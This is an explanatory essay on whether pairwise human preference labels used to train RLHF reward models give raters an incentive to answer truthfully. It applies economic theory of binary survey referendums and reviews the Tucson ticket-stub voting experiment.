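# Incentive compatibility of pairwise preference labels for training reward models

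## How pairwise labels are collected and what a truthful label is

A reward model scores a language model's outputs. Developers train it on pairwise labels, each of which records which of two outputs to the same prompt a person picked. A large collection of these labels takes the place of a written definition of a good answer. Developers then train the language model further to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

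A rater supplies a pairwise label by choosing between two options, and it matters whether raters have a reason to answer truthfully. Economists call a question or procedure incentive compatible when answering truthfully is in the respondent's own interest. They have studied this property for decades in auctions, votes and surveys, and those who estimate the money value of goods not sold in markets have worked out when a single yes-or-no question has it. A rater's task looks similar, but how similar it is depends on how the label is used, what the rater gets for it, and what a truthful label would report.

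### From a click to a trained model

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, write each record as a prompt *x*, two outputs *y₁* and *y₂*, and a label *z*, which is 1 if the rater picked *y₁* and 0 if *y₂*. In the standard setup, both outputs are independent samples from the language model being trained.

Some interfaces collect more than one bit per comparison. In *Lecture 8* of his online course on RLHF, Lambert shows an eight-point scale from the early work on Claude, which forces the rater to favor one answer, and a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. He reports that almost everyone reduces such graded answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. OpenAI's introduction of ChatGPT described trainers who ranked several outputs at once. These rankings can also be converted into pairwise labels, with a ranking of four outputs giving six pairs.

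The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns the choices into scores. It assumes that the chance of choosing one output over another depends only on the difference between their scores *r*:

$$P(y_1 \text{ chosen over } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Solving for the score gap gives ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of raters who choose *y₁*. The gap is zero if raters split evenly, ln(0.7/0.3) or about 0.85 if 70% choose *y₁*, and about 2.2 if 90% do. Only gaps have meaning here, since adding ten points to both scores leaves *p* unchanged.

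Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the model. Each label contributes a gradient on the score gap equal in size to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. At a gap of 0.85, a label for *y₁* widens the gap with a gradient of 0.3, and a label for *y₂* narrows it with a gradient of 0.7. Seven labels for *y₁* and three for *y₂* therefore cancel out, and the gap stays at 0.85. Developers seldom have ten labels on one pair, though. The reward model is a neural network that generalises across similar prompts and outputs, so one label shifts the scores of many outputs that the rater never saw.

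The formula does not depend on why a rater chose a response. Suppose 70% of careful raters prefer *y₁*, but half of all raters toss a coin instead. The observed share falls to 60% and the gap to 0.41, less than half what it would be if every rater were careful. The individual records don't show which choices were coin tosses.

In the last step the developer trains the language model itself, now called the policy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a loop in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. OpenAI combines signals from several sources, so pairwise labels are one influence among others. They matter most where nobody can check an answer mechanically. A developer can reward the correct result for a mathematics problem, but Lambert points out that a request for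 a poem has no correct answer.

### Who supplies the labels, and what they get

Paid annotators do this work. Anthropic says in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks. It commits to fair compensation but does not say whether workers are paid by the task or by the hour. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists human trainers, users and researchers among the company's sources of training data. According to Lambert, a typical contract for human data costs around $500,000 and the data arrives in batches. Lambert says buyers throw away much of the early batches while they settle their goals and methods.

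Platforms often pay annotators a fixed sum per task, whichever output they pick. An answer can still count against the annotator later, because buyers check answers. For InstructGPT, whose training procedure ChatGPT inherited, OpenAI compared prospective annotators' answers with its researchers' own. It applied a "soft" rejection to those who agreed less than 75% of the time (Coyne 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*).

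Volunteers on public comparison sites are unpaid. On the best known site, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, votes for one or declares a tie, and then learns which models they were. In return, the visitor gets free use of the models and a very small influence on a public ranking. The votes are valuable to others. According to Lambert, Arena reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, about eight months after it began selling comparison testing to companies.

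Users of a product supply labels while doing something else. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers to their prompt, with the words "Which response do you prefer? Your choice will help make ChatGPT better." This wording comes from *Stupid Feature*, a complaint on OpenAI's community forum. Its writer had received two practically identical answers and, on other occasions, had to choose between two wrong ones. Google has a similar feature in AI Studio, its site for people who build on its models. Under Google's *Feedback* policy, the company records the prompt, the responses offered and the vote, and participation is voluntary. Users who vote gain only the prospect of a better product some day, since they would have received an answer anyway. Cai and Li describe such users as "neither incentivized nor obligated" to judge consistently, but grant that nobody is better placed to judge answers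 to the users' own questions.

Product users also cannot tell from the screen how their choice will be used. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says that some applications train future models on these comparisons, while others use them only to compare models. OpenAI's 2025 account mentions side-by-side preferences as a measure in small tests before a release. OpenAI did add user feedback as a reward signal in a GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew, but that feedback consisted of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single answers rather than comparisons.

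The companies' data policies allow for training on conversations that have user feedback. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that a conversation may be used for training if the user gives feedback on it, even if the user has opted out. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists preference data from reinforcement learning in the training corpus and allows for training on chats that users have rated. Anthropic does not break the preference data down by who or what produced it, so the share that comes from users is unknown.

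### What incentive compatibility asks of a label

Incentive compatibility is a property of the procedure, so a respondent who tells the truth when lying would benefit them does not make the procedure incentive compatible. The strong form, strategyproofness, means that telling the truth is at least as good for the respondent as any other report, whatever the others report. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, bidders can do no better than to bid what the object is worth to them, and they need not think about their rivals. If the winner pays their own bid instead, bidders gain by bidding below their true value, and how far below depends on what they expect their rivals to bid. Weaker forms of incentive compatibility require only that telling the truth is in a respondent's interest when the other participants are truthful too.

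A flat fee per task trivially meets the strong definition. The annotator earns the same for a truthful click and a false one, so truth is "at least as good" as anything else. But the definition assumes that the annotator already knows which output is better, and finding out takes work. Because the fee is fixed, annotators earn the most per hour by clicking as quickly as possible.

The guidelines for 16 annotators in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) require them to note what the query asks for, read each report in full, reread the two side by side, and only then choose and write a justification. The stated purpose is to prevent a "common failure mode" in which annotators decide after skimming the first few paragraphs. An incentive for truthful labels must therefore make raters willing to form a judgment as well as report it.

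Economists met a related problem in contingent valuation surveys, which ask people what they would pay for something that has no market price, such as cleaner water in a lake, so that a government can compare the benefit with the cost. In the referendum format, the interviewer describes a programme and what it would add to the household's taxes, say $40 a year, and asks the respondent to vote for or against it. The sum varies between respondents, and analysts use the share of yes votes at each sum to estimate how much people value the programme. They often fit a logistic curve to those shares, the same function used in the Bradley-Terry model.

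The vote closely resembles a pairwise label because there are two possible answers, the respondent's reward does not depend on the choice, and nobody can look up the correct answer. In theory, the respondent votes truthfully only under certain conditions, mainly that they believe the vote may influence this outcome and no other.

### By whose standard is an output better?

Respondents in a survey referendum know what the vote is about, but the question "Which response is better?" doesn't specify whose standard to use. A rater might report a personal taste, apply the developer's guidelines, or vote on how models ought to behave. Without a specified standard, there is no way to determine which label would be untruthful.

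Coyne addresses this ambiguity by separating three roles that an annotator's judgment can have. Under *extension*, annotators apply the designers' own judgments to cases the designers have no time to decide, and the designers may overrule any answer they would not have given. Under *evidence*, annotators supply independent information, either about a fact (is this dosage correct?) or about what the community believes or prefers (would people here find this offensive?). Under *authority*, annotators have standing to settle the matter because of whom they represent, and their verdict gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer disagrees. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature".

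These can differ even for a single pair of outputs. Suppose a user asks whether a city should adopt rent control. Output A argues against it and gives accurate reasons. Output B presents both sides' arguments without taking a position, but gets one figure wrong. The rater likes blunt answers, believes that most people in the city would rather not have a chatbot tell them how to vote, and thinks that a system with millions of users should stay out of local politics. The developer's guidelines ask for neutrality on contested political questions.

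| What the label reports | The question the rater answers | Truthful choice |
|---|---|---|
| Own taste | Which answer would I rather receive? | A |
| Extension | Which answer fits the developer's guidelines? | B |
| Evidence about facts | Which answer is accurate? | A |
| Evidence about the community | Which answer would most people here prefer? | B |
| Authority | Which answer should the system give? | B |

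If the developer rewrote its guidelines to favour clear verdicts, the extension answer would switch to A and the authority answer would stay at B. The rater's opinions are the same in every row.

The stored record is also the same, a one or a zero. If a hundred raters all think exactly like this one, but sixty answer by their own taste and forty by the guidelines, the Bradley-Terry fit finds a 60% share and a gap of 0.41. This looks like a mild majority preference for A, although the raters disagree only about what the question was. Coyne calls this fragmentation and suggests that it may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. This is a conjecture based on the wording and design of published training procedures, and he asks for experiments on how instructions change what annotators do.

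The wording of instructions to annotators varies. Coyne classes InstructGPT under extension because its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". Yet they told annotators to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standards. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which Coyne classes under evidence. In the 2023 *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, Lambert explicitly asked for personal taste, defining helpful as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". The guidelines for the 16 readers of research reports leave less to taste, with four set dimensions and a list of good and bad signs for each.

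ChatGPT's wording mixes two cues, because the question is about taste but the next sentence explains how the answer will be used, a kind of framing that Coyne counts as a cue for authority.

Coyne's scheme has no separate category for personal taste. Taste can serve as evidence of what a population prefers, if the raters are a fair sample of that population. It can also count as an exercise of authority, since Coyne allows that a bare request for a preference need not ask for evidence of anything. But he ties authority to a random or representative pool and to the designers' consent. Volunteers and product users select themselves, so by his criteria their choices carry little authority, even if the on-screen wording sounds like an invitation to vote. Raters also may not have a settled taste to report. When ten raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated 75 comparisons after three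 days, they chose the same side 68.0% of the time.

The choice of standard also determines which incentives make sense. Under extension, the developer holds the right answer, so it can mix items with known answers into the tasks and dismiss annotators who miss too many. It can do the same when labels are evidence about facts, if it knows those facts. Coyne argues that developers should neither use such tests nor score raters by their agreement with one another when labels are evidence of a population's preferences or an exercise of authority, because disagreement is then part of what the labels should record.

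The wrong kind of check can penalize truthful answers. An annotator who is asked "which do you prefer?" and knows that the buyer keeps only people who agree with its researchers has good reason to guess and report the researchers' preference. Labels under extension thus raise a familiar problem of supervising paid work. The economists' results on referendums are relevant to labels that nobody can mark right or wrong, where a rater reports a taste or casts a vote. Most clicks from volunteers and product users are labels of this kind.

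## When a single binary question is answered truthfully in theory

Strategic survey respondents are people who act in their own interest, and for some questions, telling the truth serves that interest best. Richard Carson, Theodore Groves and Mark Machina made this point in a paper for *Stated Preference* (2000), the proceedings of a workshop sponsored by the US Environmental Protection Agency. They rejected two positions in a long disagreement among economists over how to interpret votes in survey referendums. Paul Samuelson had argued in 1954 that each person has a selfish interest in sending false signals about how much they want a public good, and he mentioned surveys specifically. Many economists took this to mean that strategic respondents lie and that surveys are therefore useless. Many people who ran surveys assumed that respondents told the truth.

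Carson and Groves published a fuller version of the theory in 2007. Their later commentary, *Incentive and information properties of preference questions* (2011), starts by dividing questions into consequential and inconsequential ones. A question is consequential if the respondent believes the answer may influence some decision and cares about that decision. If a tobacco company asks a non-smoker about a new low-nicotine cigarette, the non-smoker may believe the company will listen, but the question is still inconsequential if they don't care what the company sells. It makes sense to ask which answer serves the respondent best only for consequential questions.

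### The pivotal voter

Suppose 101 people vote on whether to buy a good for everyone in the group at $10 each. If more than half vote yes, all of them pay and all of them get the good. Otherwise nobody pays and nobody gets it. One voter values the good at $12, so she would be $2 better off if the proposal passed. Her vote can matter in only one situation:

| Yes votes among the other 100 | Her gain if she votes yes | Her gain if she votes no |
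|---|---|---|
| 49 or fewer | $0 (fails) | $0 (fails) |
| Exactly 50 | $2 (passes) | $0 (fails) |
| 51 or more | $2 (passes) | $2 (passes) |

Voting yes is never worse for her than voting no, and it is better in the middle row, where economists call the voter pivotal. For someone who values the good at $7, each $2 in the table becomes a loss of $3, and voting no is never worse. Neither needs to guess how the others will vote, so the procedure is strategyproof.

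This result was already familiar from voting theory, where the usual reference is Robin Farquharson's 1969 work. Carson, Groves and colleagues (2004), in *Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits*, attach two conditions to it. The first is that the outcome must bind everybody, including those who voted against it. The second, the take-it-or-leave-it condition, is that the vote must not influence any other offer the voters might receive, which also rules out trading support on one issue for support on another.

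The expected gain from voting yes instead of no is

$$p \times d \times (v - c)$$

where *v* is the value of the good to the voter, *c* is the price, *d* is the chance that the other votes split evenly, and *p* is the chance that the vote binds at all. In the example *v* − *c* is $2 and *p* is 1. If each of the other 100 voters is equally likely to vote either way, *d* is about 8%, and a yes is worth 16 cents to her. If each of them votes yes with a probability of 60%, *d* falls to about 1% and the gain to 2 cents. At 70% the chance of an even split is roughly 1 in 77,000, and the gain is a few thousandths of a cent.

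The gain is now almost zero, but its sign has not changed. Since *p* and *d* are probabilities, they can't be negative, so only the sign of *v* − *c* determines whether yes or no is the better vote. The rest of the theory of the single binary choice builds on this result.

### From a binding vote to a survey

Unlike a binding referendum, a survey asks only a sample of the public, and officials don't have to follow the results. They may respond to the size of the majority, or never look at the results at all. Carson and colleagues consider each of these differences separately and argue that none changes which answer is best.

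Many real referendums are advisory. Norway's vote on joining the European Union was one, and some observers expected the government to stay out if the majority in favour was very slim. An advisory vote still matters to the voter as long as a yes makes the government more likely to go ahead.

Truthful voting does not require a fixed threshold either. Majority rule is a special case in which the chance that the project goes ahead jumps from zero to one at a single point. The chance could instead climb gradually with the share of yes votes, or climb in some places and stay flat in others. As long as it never falls when support rises, and rises somewhere, a supporter cannot gain by voting no. Economists call this condition weak monotonicity. It would fail if officials treated support above 80% as a sign of an organised campaign and dropped the project. A supporter who expected a landslide might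 then vote no to keep support from passing 80%.

In the formula, *p* is the probability that the vote is binding, which may be less than one. If *d* is 8%, the voter who values the good at $12 gains 16 cents from voting yes when *p* is 100%, about 3 cents when it is 20%, and less than a fifth of a cent when it is 1%. She should vote yes in all three cases.

For sampling, Carson and colleagues rely on a 1978 result by Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont. People in a random sample face the same choice as voters in a full referendum, because each answer can push the decision only one way or the other. Together, these steps extend the incentive to answer truthfully from a binding vote to an advisory survey.

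Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, turned the argument into a short general proof. They let *P* stand for the probability of the project, given everyone's votes and whatever else influences the officials. If *U*₁ is the respondent's utility with the project and *U*₀ the utility without it, the effect of abandoning the truthful vote is

$$\Delta EU = \left[P(\text{false vote}) - P(\text{truthful vote})\right] \times (U_1 - U_0)$$

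For a supporter, the second factor is positive and the first is zero or negative, because falsely answering no cannot make the project more likely. For an opponent, both signs flip. The product is therefore zero or negative in both cases, whatever the other respondents do.

The proof requires four conditions: the respondent cares about the outcome, the authority can collect the payment, the question asks for a yes or no on a single project, and the influence is weakly monotonic. It also assumes that officials would carry out the same project at the same cost that the question describes. Vossler and colleagues say that dropping any of the four conditions removes incentive compatibility, though they can't rule out that some other set of conditions would also work.

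The formulas use expected utility, the standard assumption that people weigh each outcome by its probability. *Consequentiality* (Carson, Groves and List, 2014) presents a version of the model that relaxes this assumption. A weaker assumption could be enough because, with only two possible outcomes, a truthful vote moves some probability from the worse one to the better one, and anyone who prefers a higher chance of the better outcome will favor that shift.

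### When the influence is zero

Under majority rule, telling the truth is only weakly best, because the voter's choice makes no difference in two rows of the table. This is usually harmless, but a voter who is certain that the others already form a majority puts *d* at zero, which makes the question inconsequential for that voter even if the belief is wrong. Vossler and colleagues describe a rule that avoids this problem, in which the project goes ahead with a probability equal to the share of yes votes. Among 100 voters, each yes then adds one percentage point, so telling the truth is strictly better than lying for everyone who isn't indifferent.

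If *p* or *d* is zero, every answer is worth the same to the respondent, so economic theory doesn't predict which one they will give. Carson, Groves and Machina grant that such respondents may tell the truth anyway, but find nothing in economic theory to support or deny it. Carson and colleagues add that when an answer affects nothing, it isn't always clear what telling the truth would mean. They deal with this by treating the answers to a vote that is certain to be binding as the truth.

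In theory, a vote with a one-in-a-thousand chance of counting gives an incentive in the same direction as one that certainly counts, but a vote with no chance of counting gives none. Experimenters have tested this by varying *p*, the probability that the vote counts, to see whether answers change between zero and positive values.

Effort is one of two reasons to expect a less abrupt change in practice, since a gain of a fraction of a cent won't pay for the time it takes to form a judgment. Carson and colleagues consider a model in which people decide more carefully as *p* rises, so the random part of their answers shrinks. As *p* falls, individual answers could then get noisier while still leaning the truthful way on average.

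The other reason is that people may care about how they vote as well as about what happens. Chen and Schonger, in *Social Preferences or Sacred Values*, call such motives deontological and propose to detect them by varying the probability that a decision has consequences. Suppose a voter values a conservation project at $6, would have to pay $10 for it, and gets satisfaction worth five cents from supporting conservation, whether or not the vote counts. With *d* at 8%, a yes in a binding vote costs him 32 cents in expectation, so he votes no. If the vote has only a 10% chance of binding, the expected cost drops to about 3 cents, and he votes yes. His preferences are the same in both cases. The rule that the sign is constant for every *p* above zero holds for people who care only about outcomes, and other motives are more likely to change a vote when *p* is low.

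### Why the alternatives must exclude each other

Whether people answer truthfully can depend on whether payment is compulsory. Suppose a charity asks, "Would you give $10 to a fund for this project if we started one?" A person who wants the project has an incentive to say yes even if they don't intend to give anything, because a yes encourages the charity to start the fund, and other people may then pay for it. Carson, Groves and Machina therefore expect such surveys to overstate what people are willing to pay, and actual donations to understate it.

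Private goods cause similar trouble. If a company asks whether people would buy a new product, anyone who might conceivably want it should say yes, since a yes makes the product more likely to reach the shops and nobody has to buy it. For a product that is already on sale, the same customer should pretend to be more sensitive to price than they are, in the hope of a lower price. The authors summarise the incentives by type of good, assuming that the respondent would want the good if it were free:

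| What the question concerns | Is truth the best answer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new public good, with compulsory payment | Yes | A yes brings the cost as well as the good |
| A new public good, with voluntary payment | No | A yes helps to start the fund, and others may pay |
| A new private good | No | A yes adds an option that nobody has to take |
| Which of two new public goods to provide | Yes | Helping one means hurting the other |
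| A change to an existing private good | Yes, for people who use it | The new version replaces the old one |

The fourth row involves no payment. In the EPA workshop paper's example, a charity will build one of two monuments in the centre of town and asks residents which they prefer. Naming the monument they like less would only make it more likely that they have to look at it. In the example for the last row, a bar serves only one draft beer, and the owner asks patrons whether to replace a domestic brand at $1 with an import at $2. Compulsory payment and a direct contest between two goods are thus two ways to ensure that a respondent who helps one alternative gives up the other.

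The take-it-or-leave-it condition does the same job for offers outside the question. Take a person who values a good at $6 and faces a price of $10. In an ordinary vote she should say no, because passage would cost her $4. Now change the rule so that if the vote passes, everyone gets the good, but there is only a 20% chance that they have to pay for it. If the vote passes, her expected gain is

$$0.2 \times (6 - 10) + 0.8 \times 6 = -0.8 + 4.8 = 4$$

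She should vote yes. An analyst who took that to mean the good is worth at least $10 to her would be wrong by $4 or more. The expected payment is $10 times the chance of having to pay, so with a 20% chance, anyone who values the good above $2 should vote yes. With an 80% chance, the cut-off rises to $8, and she should go back to voting no. The distortion shrinks as free provision becomes less likely. Carson and colleagues derive this as a general prediction for any second outcome that everyone wants and that the vote makes more likely.

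A side offer can also push votes the other way. In many American school districts, if voters reject a proposed budget, the board can propose a smaller one. Suppose a household would gain $100 from the first proposal, compared with the present budget, but $150 from a cheaper version. If it thinks the chance of getting the cheaper version after a defeat is more than two in three, it should vote against a proposal that it prefers to the present budget. Carson, Groves and Machina cite a valuation survey about a national park in the Mojave Desert where something similar seems to have happened. Answers depended on what respondents had heard about the likelihood of an alternative plan if the first one failed.

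A truthful answer can mislead if the respondent doesn't believe the stated terms. Someone who thinks that governments always spend twice what they announce will treat a $10 tax as a $20 tax and vote against a good worth $12 to them. They still have an incentive to answer truthfully, but they are answering a question about a different price. Carson, Groves and Machina note that this also happens with real votes and purchases.

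### Why a third option breaks the result

The single binary choice is special in this theory because of a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975. The theorem covers voting rules that pick one winner from three or more options, where each option can win under some set of votes and voters may rank the options in any order. Such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's favourite always wins. For surveys, this means that no question with more than two possible responses can be incentive compatible for everyone without assumptions about what respondents might prefer.

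The theorem does not apply to a choice between two options, because a voter can lie only by voting for the option they like less, which helps that option win. With three options, a voter whose favourite has no chance of winning can benefit from voting for their second choice to stop the worst option.

Carson and Groves describe a respondent who ranks C first, the status quo A second and B last. Suppose C is worth $10 to her, A $6 and B nothing, and the option with the most votes wins. If she votes for C, she gains $4 whenever her vote makes C win instead of A, and $10 whenever it makes C win instead of B. If she votes for A, she gains $6 whenever her vote makes A win instead of B, but loses $4 whenever it makes A win instead of C.

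If her vote has a 1% chance of deciding each of these contests, voting for C is worth 14 cents and voting for A only 2 cents, so she should vote truthfully. But suppose C has little support, so that her vote has only a 0.1% chance of deciding each contest involving C, and a 3% chance of deciding the contest between A and B. Voting for C is now worth about 1 cent, and voting for A nearly 18 cents. She should vote for A even though she prefers C, and an analyst would then underestimate how much she values C.

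With three options, a respondent's best answer depends on what she expects other people to do, and a survey can change those expectations by accident. Carson and Groves raise the example when discussing scripts that warn respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay. Such a script should not affect a person facing a proper binary choice, because her best answer doesn't depend on anyone else. With three options, if the script lowers her estimate of A's support, she may switch from C to A to keep B from winning.

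With more than two options, answering truthfully can still be in the respondent's interest in special cases. One is the case of equal chances above, where the respondent has no idea which options are popular. Another is when only one of several options will be removed. Suppose officials ask anglers to name their favourite lake in order to decide which lake to close. An angler who always fishes at the same lake loses nothing if a different one closes, and so has no reason to name any other lake. Carson and Groves think that most real situations fall between these special cases and those in which misreporting clearly benefits the respondent. They say that nobody knows how to weigh a vague idea of what others will choose against the strength of one's own preference.

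Misreports of this kind are hard to detect in data. A strategic respondent sometimes picks the second-best option, and an analyst who assumes honesty can explain that only as more random error. Strategic and careless answers may therefore look much the same in a fitted model. Carson and Groves warn that the usual tests, which allow for different amounts of noise, have little power to tell them apart.

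The theorem rules out formats with three or more responses, but it doesn't show that those with two are incentive compatible. A question with two possible answers is incentive compatible only if it also has just two possible outcomes. The person who voted yes to a $10 good that she valued at $6 had two possible answers but three possible outcomes: she might get nothing, get the good and pay, or get it free.

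### How little a truthful answer reveals

Carson and Groves stress that even when a single binary choice is incentive compatible, the researcher learns very little from each answer. A respondent can only make the good more or less likely to be provided at the stated price, so the researcher can only infer whether the respondent values it at more or less than that price. For example, someone who values a programme at $12 and someone who values it at $500 both vote yes at $10.

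Because each respondent answers only one yes-or-no question, this format needs many respondents. If 60 out of 100 respondents vote yes at $10, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 50% to 70% for the population. The researcher needs a group like this at each price, and must choose suitable prices before knowing what people think. Carson and Groves suspect that many complaints about the format overstating value come from fitting the wrong curve to the yes shares, or from careless treatment of the few people with very high values.

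They conclude that researchers shouldn't always use a single binary choice. A format that encourages some misreporting may be more useful if it collects more information and theory predicts the direction of the misreporting. For example, if a survey asks people to name the most they would pay, someone who values the good at $6 and expects it to cost $10 should answer zero to make an unwelcome purchase less likely. A large number of zeros is then partly a result of the incentives, and an analyst who knows this need not conclude that everyone who answered zero places no value on the good.

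### Asking more than once

The obvious remedy is to ask each person several binary questions. In a popular version, the interviewer asks the question at $10, then repeats it at a higher price after a yes or a lower price after a no. This considerably reduces statistical uncertainty if people compare both prices with the same fixed value.

Carson, Groves and Machina argue that respondents have good reasons not to answer a second price question truthfully. A respondent who values the good at $18 and has said yes at $10 learns from a follow-up question about $15 that the good was apparently available for $10. She may now say no and hold out for the earlier price. A respondent who said no at $10 and is then asked about $6 may suspect that another no will lower the price again. Someone else may assume that the real cost is between the two figures, say $8, and reject an offer of $6 for a good they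 value at $7. Carson, Groves and Machina expect the second question to lower estimates of value overall, so the researcher gains precision but likely introduces bias.

Vossler and colleagues worked out when a sequence of binary questions keeps its incentives. In their setup, each question offers one project against the status quo, and respondents see all the questions before they start. As with a single question, they must care about the outcomes, the authority must be able to make them pay, and a yes must never make a project less likely. Three further requirements replace the condition that there is only one project:

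- At most one project can go ahead.
- Each vote affects the chance of at most one possible policy, and the votes on at most one project affect any given policy. The authors call this independence between choice sets.
- Each project in the survey corresponds to exactly one policy that the authority might carry out, with the same features and the same cost.

The limit of one project matters because goods can substitute for one another. Suppose a household would pay $12 for a park north of town and $12 for one south of it, but only $15 for both. If each park costs $10, the household wants one but not both, because the second would add only $3 in value. If both could go ahead, its best vote on the southern park would depend on how likely the northern one was to be built, and an analyst couldn't work out from its votes how much it values either park.

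Under the full set of conditions, changing a vote on one project shifts probability only between that project and the status quo. The proof for a single question then applies to each vote separately. The effects of false votes add up, and none can be positive, so no combination of them can help the voter.

Researchers can meet these conditions by drawing lots. In a procedure designed by Vossler and colleagues, participants vote on 12 tree-planting projects, and a 12-sided die then selects one. That project goes ahead with a probability equal to its share of yes votes, and votes on the other 11 have no effect. With 100 participants, one yes vote raises a project's overall chance of going ahead by 1 in 1,200, so a person who would gain $2 from the project gains about a sixth of a cent, on average, by voting yes. The incentive is tiny, but lying on any of the 12 questions can only reduce a participant's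 expected gain. This assumes that participants ignore any wider use of their answers.

The analysis gets harder when participants think their vote could affect more than one decision. Vossler and colleagues told participants that government agencies would also see the results, so each vote could influence both a particular row of trees and future policy on tree planting. Truth then remains the best answer only if the project matches both the immediate outcome and the later policy, or if the participant believes the vote won't influence one of them. Otherwise, a person who likes the project but fears how officials will use the result may have reason to vote against the project.

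Respondents seldom know how anyone will use their answers, so their incentives depend on what they believe. A respondent may have several theories about how officials will decide, and truth is still best if every theory meets the conditions and at least one gives the vote some influence. Respondents' beliefs about one another matter little, except in the extreme case where a voter is certain that the result is already settled.

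It is much harder to persuade people that each of their answers will be treated separately. A laboratory can promise to use only one randomly drawn question, and can roll the die in front of the participants. Carson and Groves doubt that the public would believe such a promise from an agency that had paid for a survey. People would more plausibly expect the agency to combine all their answers, and under most ways of combining them, some respondents' best answer to one question depends on their answer to another. Fitting a reward model to a collection of labels also combines answers.

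## Experiments that vary whether an answer counts

If the theory of the single binary choice is right, the share of yes votes should be the same whenever the vote has any chance of binding, and may differ only when that chance is zero. Experimenters can test this by putting the same proposal to several groups, giving each group a different chance that its vote binds, and rolling a die to decide whether it does.

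### The ticket-stub referendum

Carson and colleagues ran such a test at a sports card show in Tucson, Arizona, in April 2001. They offered visitors $10 to spend about half an hour in an adjoining room, where the experimenter showed the group a small metal box with a crank, called "Mr. Twister". If more than half of the group voted to fund the box, everyone would pay $10, the experimenter would turn the crank, and everyone would get a ticket stub from the 1996 baseball game in which Cal Ripken Jr. broke the world record for consecutive games played. Otherwise nobody would pay or get a stub.

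The souvenir suited the theory, which requires that voters have no other way to get the good. Such stubs rarely came up for sale, and only one of the more than 400 participants had seen one before. One of the researchers had been at the game and gathered them in and around the ballpark.

One group knew that its vote would be binding. In three more groups, a successful proposal took effect only if a ten-sided die landed on certain numbers. The instructions for a fifth group described the vote as hypothetical. In the last two groups, everyone would get a stub if the proposal passed, and the die determined only whether they had to pay for it. Nobody took part more than once.

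| If the proposal passes | Voters | Yes votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays and gets a stub | 96 | 44 | 45.8% |
| 80% chance that everyone pays and gets a stub | 46 | 19 | 41.3% |
| 50% chance that everyone pays and gets a stub | 52 | 25 | 48.1% |
| 20% chance that everyone pays and gets a stub | 50 | 22 | 44.0% |
| Nothing happens | 58 | 35 | 60.3% |
| Everyone gets a stub, 80% chance of paying | 55 | 32 | 58.2% |
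| Everyone gets a stub, 20% chance of paying | 49 | 35 | 71.4% |

These figures come from the 2004 draft. In their 2014 journal article, Carson and colleagues also conclude that the results fit the theory.

In the first four rows, the yes share was between 41% and 48% and didn't rise or fall steadily with the chance of binding. Chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 92% of the time (chi-square test, p = 0.92). When the vote could not count, the share was 60.3%, compared with 45.1% in those four groups combined (p = 0.037). The theory allows for this pattern, in which the yes share differs only when the chance of binding is zero.

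The groups were small, though. The yes share differed by only 1.8 points between a 20% chance and certainty, but the margin of error on that difference is about 17 points either way, so the experiment could have missed an effect as large as the one at zero. The break at zero is statistically significant only because the researchers pooled the four groups. Support was 14.5 points higher in the hypothetical vote than among the 96 binding voters alone, with a margin of error of about 16 points. A straight line falling from 54% at zero to 43% at certainty fits all five shares within sampling error, although a break at zero fits them better.

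The hypothetical group differed from the others in the wording of its instructions ("would" rather than "will") as well as in the chance that its answers would count. The schedule also listed seven session times for seven treatments. If each treatment had a single session, anything peculiar to that session, such as an enthusiastic fan, would look like an effect of the treatment. Some people could not come at their assigned time, which weakened the random assignment. To check whether this mattered, Carson and colleagues controlled for income, age and other characteristics, and the results barely changed.

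### What voters did when a yes could bring a free stub

The last two rows of the table come from a deliberate violation of the take-it-or-leave-it condition. As in the earlier $10 example, the cut-off for voting yes is $2 with a 20% chance of having to pay and $8 with an 80% chance.

Support was higher in both groups, which together voted yes 64% of the time, compared with 45% in the four groups with no free stubs and a vote that could count (p = 0.001). Support fell as the expected price rose, from 71% at $2 to 58% at $8 and about 45% at the full $10, as we would expect if people were responding to that price. An analyst who ignored the free stubs would conclude that 71% of people valued a stub at $10 or more.

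The theory also predicts that support falls as free provision becomes less likely. Support fell from 71% to 58%, but the one-sided p-value is 0.08, so the evidence for this prediction is weaker.

These voters clearly did not just report whether the stub was worth $10 to them. But the experimenter had read out the link between a yes vote and a free stub, and had rolled the die in front of them. The result shows that people use an obvious incentive to misreport, but it is no evidence that they would find a hidden one.

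### Noisier answers when nothing is at stake

Votes were also more random in the hypothetical group. Carson and colleagues estimated this randomness from how well they could predict a person's vote from their income, their age and whether they dealt in memorabilia. Among the groups whose vote could count, the estimated randomness did not change significantly with the chance of binding (p = 0.81), but it was considerably larger in the hypothetical group (p = 0.008). This is stronger evidence than the difference in yes shares that people vote differently when their vote cannot count. Income is normally the best predictor of a yes vote, but in the hypothetical group higher income was associated with slightly fewer yes votes.

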